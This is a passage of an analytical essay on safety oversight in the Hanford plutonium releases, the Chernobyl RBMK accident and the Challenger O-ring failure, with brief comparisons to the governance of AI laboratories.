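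Staff also faced dangers other than criticality, at least one of them deadlier. In a 1973 talk that Schlesser also reprints, a safety specialist recalled a series of explosions that had killed six employees at the speaker's laboratory about fifteen years earlier. The most common fault was a lack of proper procedures. Colleagues consoled the speaker by saying that the speaker had asked for procedures twice. The speaker replied that asking forty times would not have been enough while other ways of preventing the accidents remained untried.

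### Fallout and the releases at Hanford

People living near the bomb programme's sites could not object to experiments they did not know about. The Army did not warn nearby residents before the Trinity test, though it had soldiers ready to evacuate them. Monitors followed the cloud as it dropped radioactive dust on ranches to the north-east, but the Army evacuated nobody. Stafford Warren, the programme's chief medical officer, then told General Groves that the dust had been a potentially serious hazard and that the site was too small for another test of that size.

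DuPont, which ran the Hanford plutonium factory in Washington State during the war, proposed a practice evacuation. Groves refused because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In this case the private contractor was more cautious than the government that employed it.

Hanford's most urgent problem was iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. It escaped when workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a 1990s panel that investigated the government's secret radiation experiments, put Hanford's releases between 1944 and 1947 at nearly 685,000 curies. The National Park Service gives 739,000 curies for 1944 to 1972, so more than nine-tenths of the iodine escaped in the first few years.

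The sharp fall in iodine releases is the best evidence in the programme's favour. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army in January 1947, promptly reviewed safety at its plants. Its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford let its fuel cool for longer before dissolving it, so more of the iodine decayed, and from 1948 it fitted scrubbers that removed about 90% of the rest. By 1949 daily releases had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, even though the AEC had no outside regulator.

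On 3 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 in an operation called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories from the gases they gave off, and Hanford had become too clean to be a good target. The Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which by then ran the site, agreed to process fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, with the scrubbers off. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so 74 more days of cooling would have cut the release about 600-fold, and the scrubbers tenfold again. By this arithmetic, the same fuel would normally have released between one and two curies.

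The weather was not as planned, but Jack Healy, a Hanford radiation specialist, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The gas hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on plants briefly reached up to 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but reported that the site's radiation safety staff would resist a repeat.

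It is hard to find any benefit from the Green Run. ACHRE saw no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium factories relied on Hanford's routine surveys rather than on the Green Run.

The National Park Service blames the Green Run for cancers and other long-term illness among people downwind, while ACHRE judged its effects on public health to be quite limited. Since the Green Run accounted for only about 1% of the iodine Hanford released, any illness it caused would be hard to tell apart from the effects of the routine releases. In 1949 nobody knew that iodine reaches people mainly through milk from cows grazing on contaminated pasture. This is a fair defence of the planners, but their ignorance was also a reason for caution. Healy later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known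 about the milk.

### Who could stop the work

In the American nuclear programme, the organisations doing the work also decided whether it was safe enough. This problem was older and more general than the AEC's double role, which critics often blame for the programme's safety failures. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, in 1954 Congress told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. This conflict began too late to explain the deaths at Los Alamos, which happened under the Army, or the Green Run.

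Between 1949 and 1952 the Army's Chemical Corps scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Utah desert in 65 tests of radiological weapons. It set up a panel of outside experts to advise on safety, but the chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was a strong advocate of the weapons. He thought the health hazard slight and worried more that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would discover the site. Other panel members did press the Army about radioactive dust. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) thought that a proponent should not have led the panel, but found that the panel as a whole had dealt responsibly with the risks.

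Congress ended the AEC's double role through an act signed in October 1974, which split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a research agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). This gave commercial nuclear power an outside regulator, meaning an authority independent of the operator that can refuse permission or order work to stop. The weapons sites did not get one, and the Department of Energy regulated itself.

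The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made politicians doubt that the Energy Department could oversee safety at its own plants, so in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor them. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, the board has about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. It can investigate incidents, hold hearings and publish recommendations, to which the Energy Secretary must reply in writing. Each year it also reports unsolved problems to Congress. In January 2024, for example, it issued a recommendation after finding that Los Alamos had not analysed certain transport accidents, such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going over a cliff.

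The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot make regulations, impose penalties or order a plant to stop. The law that defines its mission still describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

An advisory body of this kind needs respected members and good information, and the government controls both. The President nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them, but only one was left by late October 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). GAO warned that the board can no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings if it goes a year without a quorum. The law also entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to information, but its chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that it could not get unredacted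 reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*).

Some hazards persist even after the board has publicised them. In June 2026 a fire broke out at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that the board counted it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. Most glove boxes in the building lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have. A regulator with the power to stop work could have made that equipment a condition of operating.

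### What secrecy did to learning

The government kept the Green Run secret until 1986. ACHRE accepted that the government had good reason to hide the purpose, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. But the committee distinguished hiding why or how the government creates a risk from hiding that the risk exists. For many atomic tests, officials warned the public of the hazard beforehand without revealing the bomb's design. A warning at Hanford would have let people stay indoors or change what they ate, though it might also have alerted Soviet intelligence.

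Much of the secrecy protected reputations. In 1946 Karl Herde, a biologist working for DuPont, visited farms near Hanford posing as a Department of Agriculture official. He told farmers he was testing a new way to measure their animals' health, and held a radiation detector to the animals' thyroids when the owners weren't looking. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Hanford gave the public no figures or warning about contaminated fish until many years later, partly because the contamination might reveal how much plutonium it was making and partly to avoid bad publicity. Mark Goodman, who studied the deliberate releases, found that the AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding what to declassify, in order to shield the agency from legal liability.

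Secrecy made errors harder to find. Hanford's scientists could measure radioactive iodine in cattle, but local doctors, vets and farmers had no reason to look for its effects and no way to challenge the site's assumptions. When the government later paid for a study of thyroid disease among people exposed as children, many residents no longer believed anything it told them about radiation. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments feared that even an impeccable study would fail to reassure them.

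Specialists in criticality learned faster. Between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s, American plants that processed uranium and plutonium had about one criticality accident a year. From 1957, people who had worked on criticality experiments set out safe limits and good practice in a guide for plant operators, and later turned them into national and international standards. Managers also hired criticality specialists and replaced tanks whose shape made an accident more likely. By the late 1960s the rate had fallen to about one a decade.

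## Soviet reactors and the Chernobyl accident

The Soviet nuclear programme shared much less about its accidents than American criticality specialists did. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, and the government kept the accident secret for decades. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine on 26 April 1986, its designers had known for more than two years that pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly strengthen the chain reaction, but the operators who pressed it did not know this.

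INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, reported on the accident twice. It wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, in one week, after Soviet experts had presented their findings in Vienna. It revised its conclusions in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which also reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission under Nikolai Shteynberg wrote one for the Soviet nuclear regulator, and a working group under Armen Abagyan wrote the other. Abagyan's group included the directors of the two institutes most responsible for the reactor, so it had more reason to defend the design.

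### How the reactor worked

Chernobyl's four reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type whose core was a cylinder of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes containing uranium fuel ran through the graphite. Water flowed up the tubes and boiled, and the steam drove turbines. Slow neutrons split uranium nuclei much more readily than fast ones. The graphite slowed the neutrons released by fission, while the water carried off the heat and absorbed some of the neutrons.

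This made boiling dangerous. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so when more of the water boiled, more neutrons remained to cause fission. The power then rose, which boiled still more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient. In most other water-cooled reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the chain reaction.

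Physicists express the strength of the effect as a change in reactivity:

reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k,

where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At steady power k is 1 and the reactivity is zero. About half a per cent of the neutrons in a well-used RBMK core appeared seconds late, as fission products decayed. Physicists call this share β. While the reactivity stays below β, any growth in power depends on the late neutrons and is slow enough to control. Above β the other neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and the power multiplies within a fraction of a second. According to INSAG-7, turning all the water to steam would have lowered the reactivity of a newly fuelled RBMK by 2β. Once the fuel had reached its usual state of wear, it would have raised the reactivity by 4β to 5β.

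The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would raise reactivity by at most 2β, after which it would fall and the reactor would shut itself down. Measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, contradicted this from 1973 onwards. As the fuel aged and staff removed the extra absorbers that came with a new core, the effect of boiling rose from slightly negative to about +5β. Shteynberg's commission attributed the high figure to a wish to make the plant more economical by burning the fuel for longer.

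The reactor was also less stable at low power. Hot fuel absorbs more neutrons, and at full power this normally outweighed the effect of the steam, but according to INSAG-1 it no longer did so below about a fifth of full power. Yet Shteynberg's commission found no evidence that anyone had calculated or measured the void coefficient below half power before the accident.

Operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods of neutron-absorbing material. Most had a graphite section below the absorber, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite section sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly grew stronger. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per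 second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water, and full insertion took about 18 seconds.

How dangerous this was depended on how many rods were already in the core. Operators tracked the number with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing power of all the inserted rods as a number of standard rods. Shteynberg's commission cited calculations, made after the accident, of what an emergency shutdown would have done at different margins:

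- With a margin of about 30 rods, it would have weakened the reaction strongly.
- With 15 rods, it would have removed less than 1β in the first six seconds.
- With 7 rods, it would have strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

The operating instructions required a margin of at least 26 rods at full power, allowed the chief engineer to approve less, and required an immediate shutdown at 15. But they presented the margin as a way to keep the power even across a very large core, and did not state that a low margin could disable the emergency shutdown. An operator might well have assumed that a rod outside the core was in reserve, since other Soviet reactors allowed full withdrawal. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

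### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

Smaller events before the Chernobyl accident had revealed the faults behind it. On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube failed in the first reactor at Leningrad, and radioactivity escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the tube.

Specialists inside the programme disagreed. In May 1976 the Ministry of Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was responsible for the reactor's design, set up a commission on RBMK safety. The commission wanted an emergency shutdown fast enough to overcome the reactivity added by sudden boiling. The Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission inferred that these engineers knew the design had caused the Leningrad accident. Leningrad's operators had also been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, but nobody told the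 managers of other RBMK plants the real causes. The faster system, which could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds, was introduced only after the Chernobyl accident.

The design institute studied the reactor's weaknesses again in 1980. It listed conditions that made an RBMK less stable, including worn fuel, a high flow of water, a low rod margin and low power. All four were present at Chernobyl on the night of the accident.

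Physicists measured the effect of the rods directly in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They found the same effect at Chernobyl's new fourth reactor, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a reduction in power might raise the reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". Specialists recommended redesigning the rods to remove the column of water beneath the graphite. They also wanted a careful analysis of how the reactor would behave in accidents and, until both were done, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

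The design institute then told other organisations and every RBMK plant that it intended to set such a limit. In a letter of 2 February 1984, it proposed that operators should fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. The limit never reached the operating instructions, and the institute did not change the rods. INSAG-7 says that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The limit would have given poor protection anyway, because a plant could have met it with a margin of only three to five rods.

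The advisory group explained the inaction by saying that many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Shteynberg's commission added that the designers knew about the fault but had never worked out how bad its consequences could be. Technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation, because less than six weeks after the explosion officials announced that every RBMK would get extra absorbers, that all the full-length rods would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and that the minimum margin would double to 30 rods.

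Secrecy therefore explains the failure after Leningrad better than the one after Ignalina. After Leningrad, officials gave a false or at least incomplete cause, and operators had no way to learn the true one. After Ignalina, the plants received a letter about the rods, but nobody explained to operators what it meant for the shutdown button or made sure anyone acted on it.

### The earlier rundown tests

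The operators at Chernobyl were trying to complete a safety test. If a power station loses its outside electricity supply, its pumps must keep cooling the reactor until diesel generators start. RBMK designers proposed to power the pumps in the meantime with a turbine still spinning after its steam had stopped. Engineers postponed the test of this idea, which they should have done before Chernobyl's fourth reactor entered service in December 1983.

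They had first tried the idea in 1982, on the third reactor. The turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and they concluded that the generator's control equipment needed improvement. They ran further tests with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Neither Soviet report gives the results, but INSAG-1 says that previous tests had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016) also calls the earlier tests unsuccessful and counts the April 1986 attempt as the fourth.

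The engineers had run the test three times without getting the result they wanted, and none of these accounts suggests that they aborted any of these runs. Any pressure from the earlier attempts at Chernobyl therefore came from failure rather than postponement, so those attempts don't support the argument that an AI laboratory would push through a safety test after repeated delays.

According to INSAG-1, the reactor had shut down at the start of earlier tests, but in 1986 the staff blocked the signal that would have shut it down so that they could repeat the test if it failed again. They may have kept the reactor running because they feared another failure, though Shteynberg's commission pointed out that the plant's procedures allowed staff to block this signal at low power.

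Electrical engineers wrote the test programme and assumed it would not affect the reactor. The station's safety group did not formally approve it. The two Soviet reports disagree on whether the programme needed approval from outside the plant. Shteynberg's commission found that national regulations did not require the managers to ask the designers or the regulator. Abagyan's group replied that the plant's operating procedures did require outside clearance for changes that affected nuclear safety. Both accounts could be true if the managers believed the test was purely electrical.

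### 25 and 26 April 1986

The staff planned to run the test while shutting the reactor down for maintenance. At 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods, they began to reduce its heat output from 3,200 megawatts (MW). By 03:47 the output was down to 1,600 MW.

The margin then fell because of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, iodine decay keeps producing xenon while fewer neutrons destroy it, so xenon builds up for some hours before it decays. Operators have to compensate by withdrawing rods.

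At 07:10 the margin was 13.2 rods, low enough that the instructions required a shutdown. The staff kept the reactor running, and the margin stayed at or below 15 until about 13:30. They had some reason to distrust the figure, since the computer's calculation left out 12 of the automatic rods, but the instructions did not cover unreliable calculations.

At 14:00 the staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at about half power for another nine hours. Xenon decayed during the wait, and the margin had recovered to 26 rods by 23:10, when the staff began to reduce power again, so the delay did not directly cause the shortage of rods. But the reactor ran for about 11 hours without its emergency cooling. The advisory group thought this had no effect on the accident, but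 saw it as a sign of how lightly the staff treated protection systems.

At 00:05 on 26 April the power was 720 MW, near the bottom of the 700–1,000 MW range intended for the test. At 00:28, with the power at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power dropped to 30 MW. Xenon built up again. The operators withdrew more rods to raise the power, but by about 01:00 they had reached only 200 MW, about 6% of full power. They decided to run the test at that level.

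At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators started two more cooling pumps, so all eight were running. The heavy flow left little steam in the core, and the water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling point. Even a small rise in power would now produce much more steam, mainly near the bottom. Xenon had also collected in the middle of the core, and the chain reactions above and below it were proceeding almost independently.

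At 01:22:30 the computer recorded the reactor's condition on magnetic tape. Engineers at another plant later used the tape to calculate a margin of about 8 rods, and Abagyan's group put it at between 6 and 8, but the people in the control room had neither figure.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators cut off steam to the turbine, which powered four of the eight pumps. Those four pumps began to slow, and over the next 35 seconds the flow through the core fell by 10–15%. According to Shteynberg's commission, the reactor's power did not rise during this time, and no instrument reading required the operators to act.

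At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the shutdown button. The commission could not establish why. As the control rods moved down, their graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Three seconds later, about as long as the graphite needed to displace the water, alarms showed that the power had passed 530 MW and was rising fast. Fuel in the lower part of the core overheated and broke up, tubes burst, and the water turned to steam, which raised the reactivity further.

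The space around the core could withstand the rupture of about two tubes at once. When more burst, the pressure lifted the reactor's cover, which tore the remaining tubes apart and jammed the control rods about halfway down. The operating log records severe shocks at 01:24. Soviet experts later calculated that the power had reached 100 times its normal maximum. By September 1986 the accident had killed 31 plant workers and emergency responders, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people.

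### How the verdict changed

INSAG-1 attributed the accident mainly to a "series of wilful violations of procedure", combined with features of the reactor. INSAG-7 withdrew or softened many of the accusations.

| What happened | The group's view in 1986 | The group's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| The staff ran the reactor below 700 MW | Safety procedures forbade this | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
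| The power fell to 30 MW | Operator error | Probably no operator error as such |
| The staff blocked the shutdown signal linked to the turbines | A violation, and the signal would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The staff disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had approved it |
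| The rod margin fell below 15 | A violation, and the operator ignored a printout showing it | A violation, but the operator probably did not know the figure |

The most important change concerned the control rods. The 1986 report described a shutdown that came too late and worked too slowly. By 1992 the group thought the shutdown itself had probably been a decisive factor in destroying the reactor.

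The group had gone wrong in 1986 because it relied on what the Soviet delegation told it. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) described the delegation's report as very frank and noted that it heavily blamed the staff. The delegation admitted some design faults, including the positive void coefficient, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported its admissions before the meeting began. But the delegation left out the effect of the control rods. Western analysts worked that out when they could not reproduce the power surge from the data they had, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

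On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. Volkov blamed the design of the core and the control rods, not the operators, and soon sent the same analysis to the country's leaders. In late May, experts from the power ministry also blamed the rods. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council on the accident. Shteynberg's commission found that the council paid too little attention to calculations that implicated the design, and reduced the causes to staff errors. Aleksandrov had a direct interest in the verdict because his own institute had scientific charge of the reactor.

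The advisory group still criticised the operators in 1992. It wrote that when the operators could not reach the planned power, they "did not stop and think" and changed the test on the spot. It also thought any responsible operator should know not to withdraw nearly all the control rods, whatever the rods' design. This is a fair criticism, although the instructions gave operators little help in seeing the danger.

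But rule-breaking alone is a weak explanation. Shteynberg's commission described how the same conditions could arise even if operators broke no rules. An RBMK could be running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cut its power to 200–300 MW. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods, and trying to shut the reactor down could then have caused the same accident. Psychologists who studied Chernobyl's staff before and after the explosion found them much like the staff of other Soviet nuclear plants, so replacing them with typical operators would probably not have removed the danger.

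The exact sequence remains uncertain. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 explanations with the recorded data in 1986 and found that only the effect of the rods was consistent with them. But three computer models that Abagyan's group described in 1991 differed widely on the surge in power, showing increases of 3.5 times, about 9 times and about 80 times. None reproduced the alarms that went off three seconds after the engineer pressed the button. The institute that designed the reactor argued that something else must have contributed, such as a disturbance in the pumps.

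Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, who went to prison for the accident, thought even the revised account was unfair. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for the trade magazine NEI, Dyatlov (1995) rejected the claim that the high flow of water had brought it close to boiling and made the reactor unstable. He had a strong personal interest in clearing the operators, but the dispute about the water does not affect the main finding about the design. The advisory group accepted that nobody might ever know for certain whether the rods were the final cause of the accident. It stressed that they could have been, and that people had known about the fault for years without correcting it.

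### How far state ownership was to blame

The first argument against state ownership is that the reactor's inspectors were not independent of its designers. Until 1984 the state committee for nuclear safety was a division of the machinery ministry, which was responsible for the design. Soviet regulations were reasonably strict as written. They required designers to list every departure from the rules and, if a reactor's reactivity could rise with its power, to prove that it was safe. Shteynberg's commission found that the design of Chernobyl's fourth reactor broke nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations, yet the designers' safety report listed no departures. The state's supervisory bodies approved it in 1975.

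State ownership also made it hard to say who was responsible. Ministries made the main decisions about a plant, while its managers had to run whatever the ministries gave them. The Soviet Union had no law on nuclear energy that made any organisation answerable for a plant as a whole. Because the government kept reorganising its ministries, some of the bodies that had made crucial decisions no longer existed. Shteynberg's commission wrote that the result was "dangerous facilities for which no one is responsible". A private electricity company that bought a reactor with a hidden fault could have sued the manufacturer, and its insurers would have had reason to ask about earlier accidents.

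Pressure to produce electricity affected decisions about Chernobyl from the start. Planners compared three types of reactor for the plant and found that the RBMK had the worst technical and economic figures. The ministries approved a gas-cooled design in 1968 but switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to obtain. The designers built an emergency system that reduced power gradually in most situations, because an abrupt shutdown could disrupt a grid that depended heavily on the plant. The pay and penalties of plant staff also favoured output over safety. Shteynberg's commission linked these incentives to some of the violations on the night of the accident, which it attributed to a habit of reaching the set goal "at all costs".

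Private owners can face all of these pressures too. A private company loses money when its reactor stands idle, and it may hide a fault to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. A state also doesn't have to inspect itself. Congress ended the AEC's double role, but no independent legislature, court or press could force a similar change on Soviet ministries. The Soviet political system therefore accounts for part of what critics might blame on state ownership.

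Of the three other causes, the weak regulator seems to have mattered most. INSAG-7 argued that an independent review would surely have exposed the design faults, but Soviet engineers had already found the most important ones and proposed corrections. No one outside the ministries could close the plants until the designers changed the rods. An outside regulator with that power could have acted on the Ignalina measurements even if the public never heard about them. Openness without such a regulator would have helped less, although operators who knew the truth about the shutdown button might have refused to run with so few rods in the core.

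Secrecy still did separate harm by keeping the Chernobyl operators from learning what had really happened at Leningrad, which would have given them a reason to take the rod margin seriously. On 25 April they ignored the margin's lower limit for more than six hours. The Leningrad staff had also run their reactor below that limit. This looks like normalization of deviance, with secrecy withholding the evidence that might have interrupted it.

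State ownership probably made all of these faults harder to correct, because the same government could approve a reactor design, demand electricity from it and keep its accidents secret. This does not mean that state ownership caused the accident. An AI laboratory whose member governments also controlled its inspectors could have the same problem, even if each government had a free press at home.

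The accident did not quickly produce a strong regulator. Five years later, Shteynberg's commission found that Soviet nuclear inspectors still had no legal basis for their work and lacked the staff and money to do it. Plants now needed clearance for even minor decisions, but of the organisations that gave it, only the regulator bore any responsibility for the results.

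## NASA's Space Shuttle and the International Space Station

NASA, the American civilian space agency, worked under much closer public scrutiny than the Soviet nuclear ministries. Congress set its budget, reporters watched its launches, and outside investigators published detailed accounts of both fatal accidents in the Space Shuttle programme. The investigators found that engineers had worried about the fault that caused each accident before it happened. But no outside regulator could stop a launch, so the engineers had to persuade managers who were also responsible for keeping to the schedule.

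### The joint that failed on Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after taking off from Florida on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. *The Cause of the Accident*, a chapter of the commission's 1986 report, attributes the loss to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas.

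Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. At each joint, the rim of one case fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to hold in the gas. Engineers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, won the contract in 1973 mainly on cost, although NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders for design and development. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, a test in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint's metal parts away from each other, the opposite of what Thiokol had calculated. This opened a gap of up to 0.052 inches just when the rings had to seal it.

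Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, strongly disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, which a branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The first warned that a leak of hot gas could be catastrophic. The commission found no reply to either memo. At this stage the government's engineers were more cautious than the private contractor, whereas at Hanford the contractor, DuPont, had been more cautious than the government when it proposed a practice evacuation.

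### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the O-ring record to develop the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters repeatedly went through the same sequence:

1. A test or flight produced a sign of danger.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
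3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They formally accepted the risk, often with a small fix or a new limit.
5. The Shuttle flew and came back, which made the same damage easier to accept next time.

The main events in the commission's record fit this pattern.

| New evidence | Response | What then became acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1977: the joint opens under pressure | Larger O-rings and thicker shims to tighten the fit | A joint that opens |
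| November 1981: hot gas erodes a first ring by 0.053 inches on the second Shuttle flight | Tests of the putty that shielded the rings, and later a new putty | Some erosion of the first ring |
| 1982: tests show that the second ring may not seal once the joint has opened | A new classification of the joint as having no backup, while flights continue | Dependence on one ring |
| January 1985: hot gas gets past first rings on the coldest launch so far | An argument that the erosion was only a third of what a ring could survive | Gas leaking past the first ring |
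| April 1985: a first ring fails in another joint and gas erodes the second | A formal constraint on launches, which a manager waives for six flights in a row | Damage to both rings |

Vaughan argued that people followed the rules and nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Someone shown the 1985 damage in 1977 would probably have refused to fly, but each decision differed only a little from the one before.

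In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explained what was wrong with the reasoning. Gas had eroded a ring a third of the way to its centre, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the centre. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Officials also had a formula that predicted erosion from the heat of the gas, but the measurements behind it were as much as double or half what it predicted. Nobody understood why some flights damaged the rings and others did not, so earlier flights could not show how bad the damage might be on the next one.

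### The night before the launch

On 27 January NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C) overnight. Cold rubber is slower to spring back and fill a gap. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct what happened next. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast that afternoon. In a teleconference with Marshall that evening, the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight.

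Marshall's managers objected that hot gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said the cold would make things worse but could not say by how much. Thiokol then asked for a private break, during which a senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company's managers reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still opposed the launch.

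NASA already had data that would have supported the engineers, but they had compared only the flights on which the rings were damaged. The commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with rings at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

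(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 300.

The senior officials who gave final approval did not know about the argument or the six waivers. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's Shuttle projects, testified that he had decided not to tell them about the argument. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. No one had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

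By then NASA had postponed the flight three times and called it off once. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book advocating a halt to the development of superhuman AI, argues that another delay would have felt too awkward. It makes the same claim about Chernobyl, although there the earlier tests had been run and had failed. The delays may have added to the pressure on Challenger's managers. But one of the postponements came a month earlier, because of another mission, and the managers had cancelled a launch over crosswinds that same day. Their rules recognised crosswinds as a hazard, but they would not stop for a worry that an engineer could not quantify, about a fault they had approved many times.

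The overall schedule probably mattered more than the run of delays. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and, as the Rogers Commission reported, was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Grounding the fleet to redesign a joint would have ended that plan.

Charles Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents Vaughan's work partly challenges, thought that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argued that managers had overruled engineers who saw the danger. This objection is serious because Ray never accepted the joint, and Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering in a memo of 31 July 1985 (reproduced by the Online Ethics Center) that the fault could kill people. If the damage still alarmed the people who understood the rings best, they had not come to see it as normal.

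Boisjoly's testimony partly answers the objection. He told the commission that laboratory tests had given him a "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in conditions like those of earlier flights. Normalization therefore explains fairly well why Thiokol's engineers let the Shuttle keep flying through 1985, but it is a weaker explanation of the night before the Challenger launch, when those engineers did object and their managers overruled them.

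### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA grounded the Shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. Booster joints caused no more accidents, but a different fault with a similar history caused the next Shuttle loss.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the Shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Ground cameras recorded the impact. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas flowed through a hole in the wing's front edge and destroyed the vehicle, killing its crew of seven.

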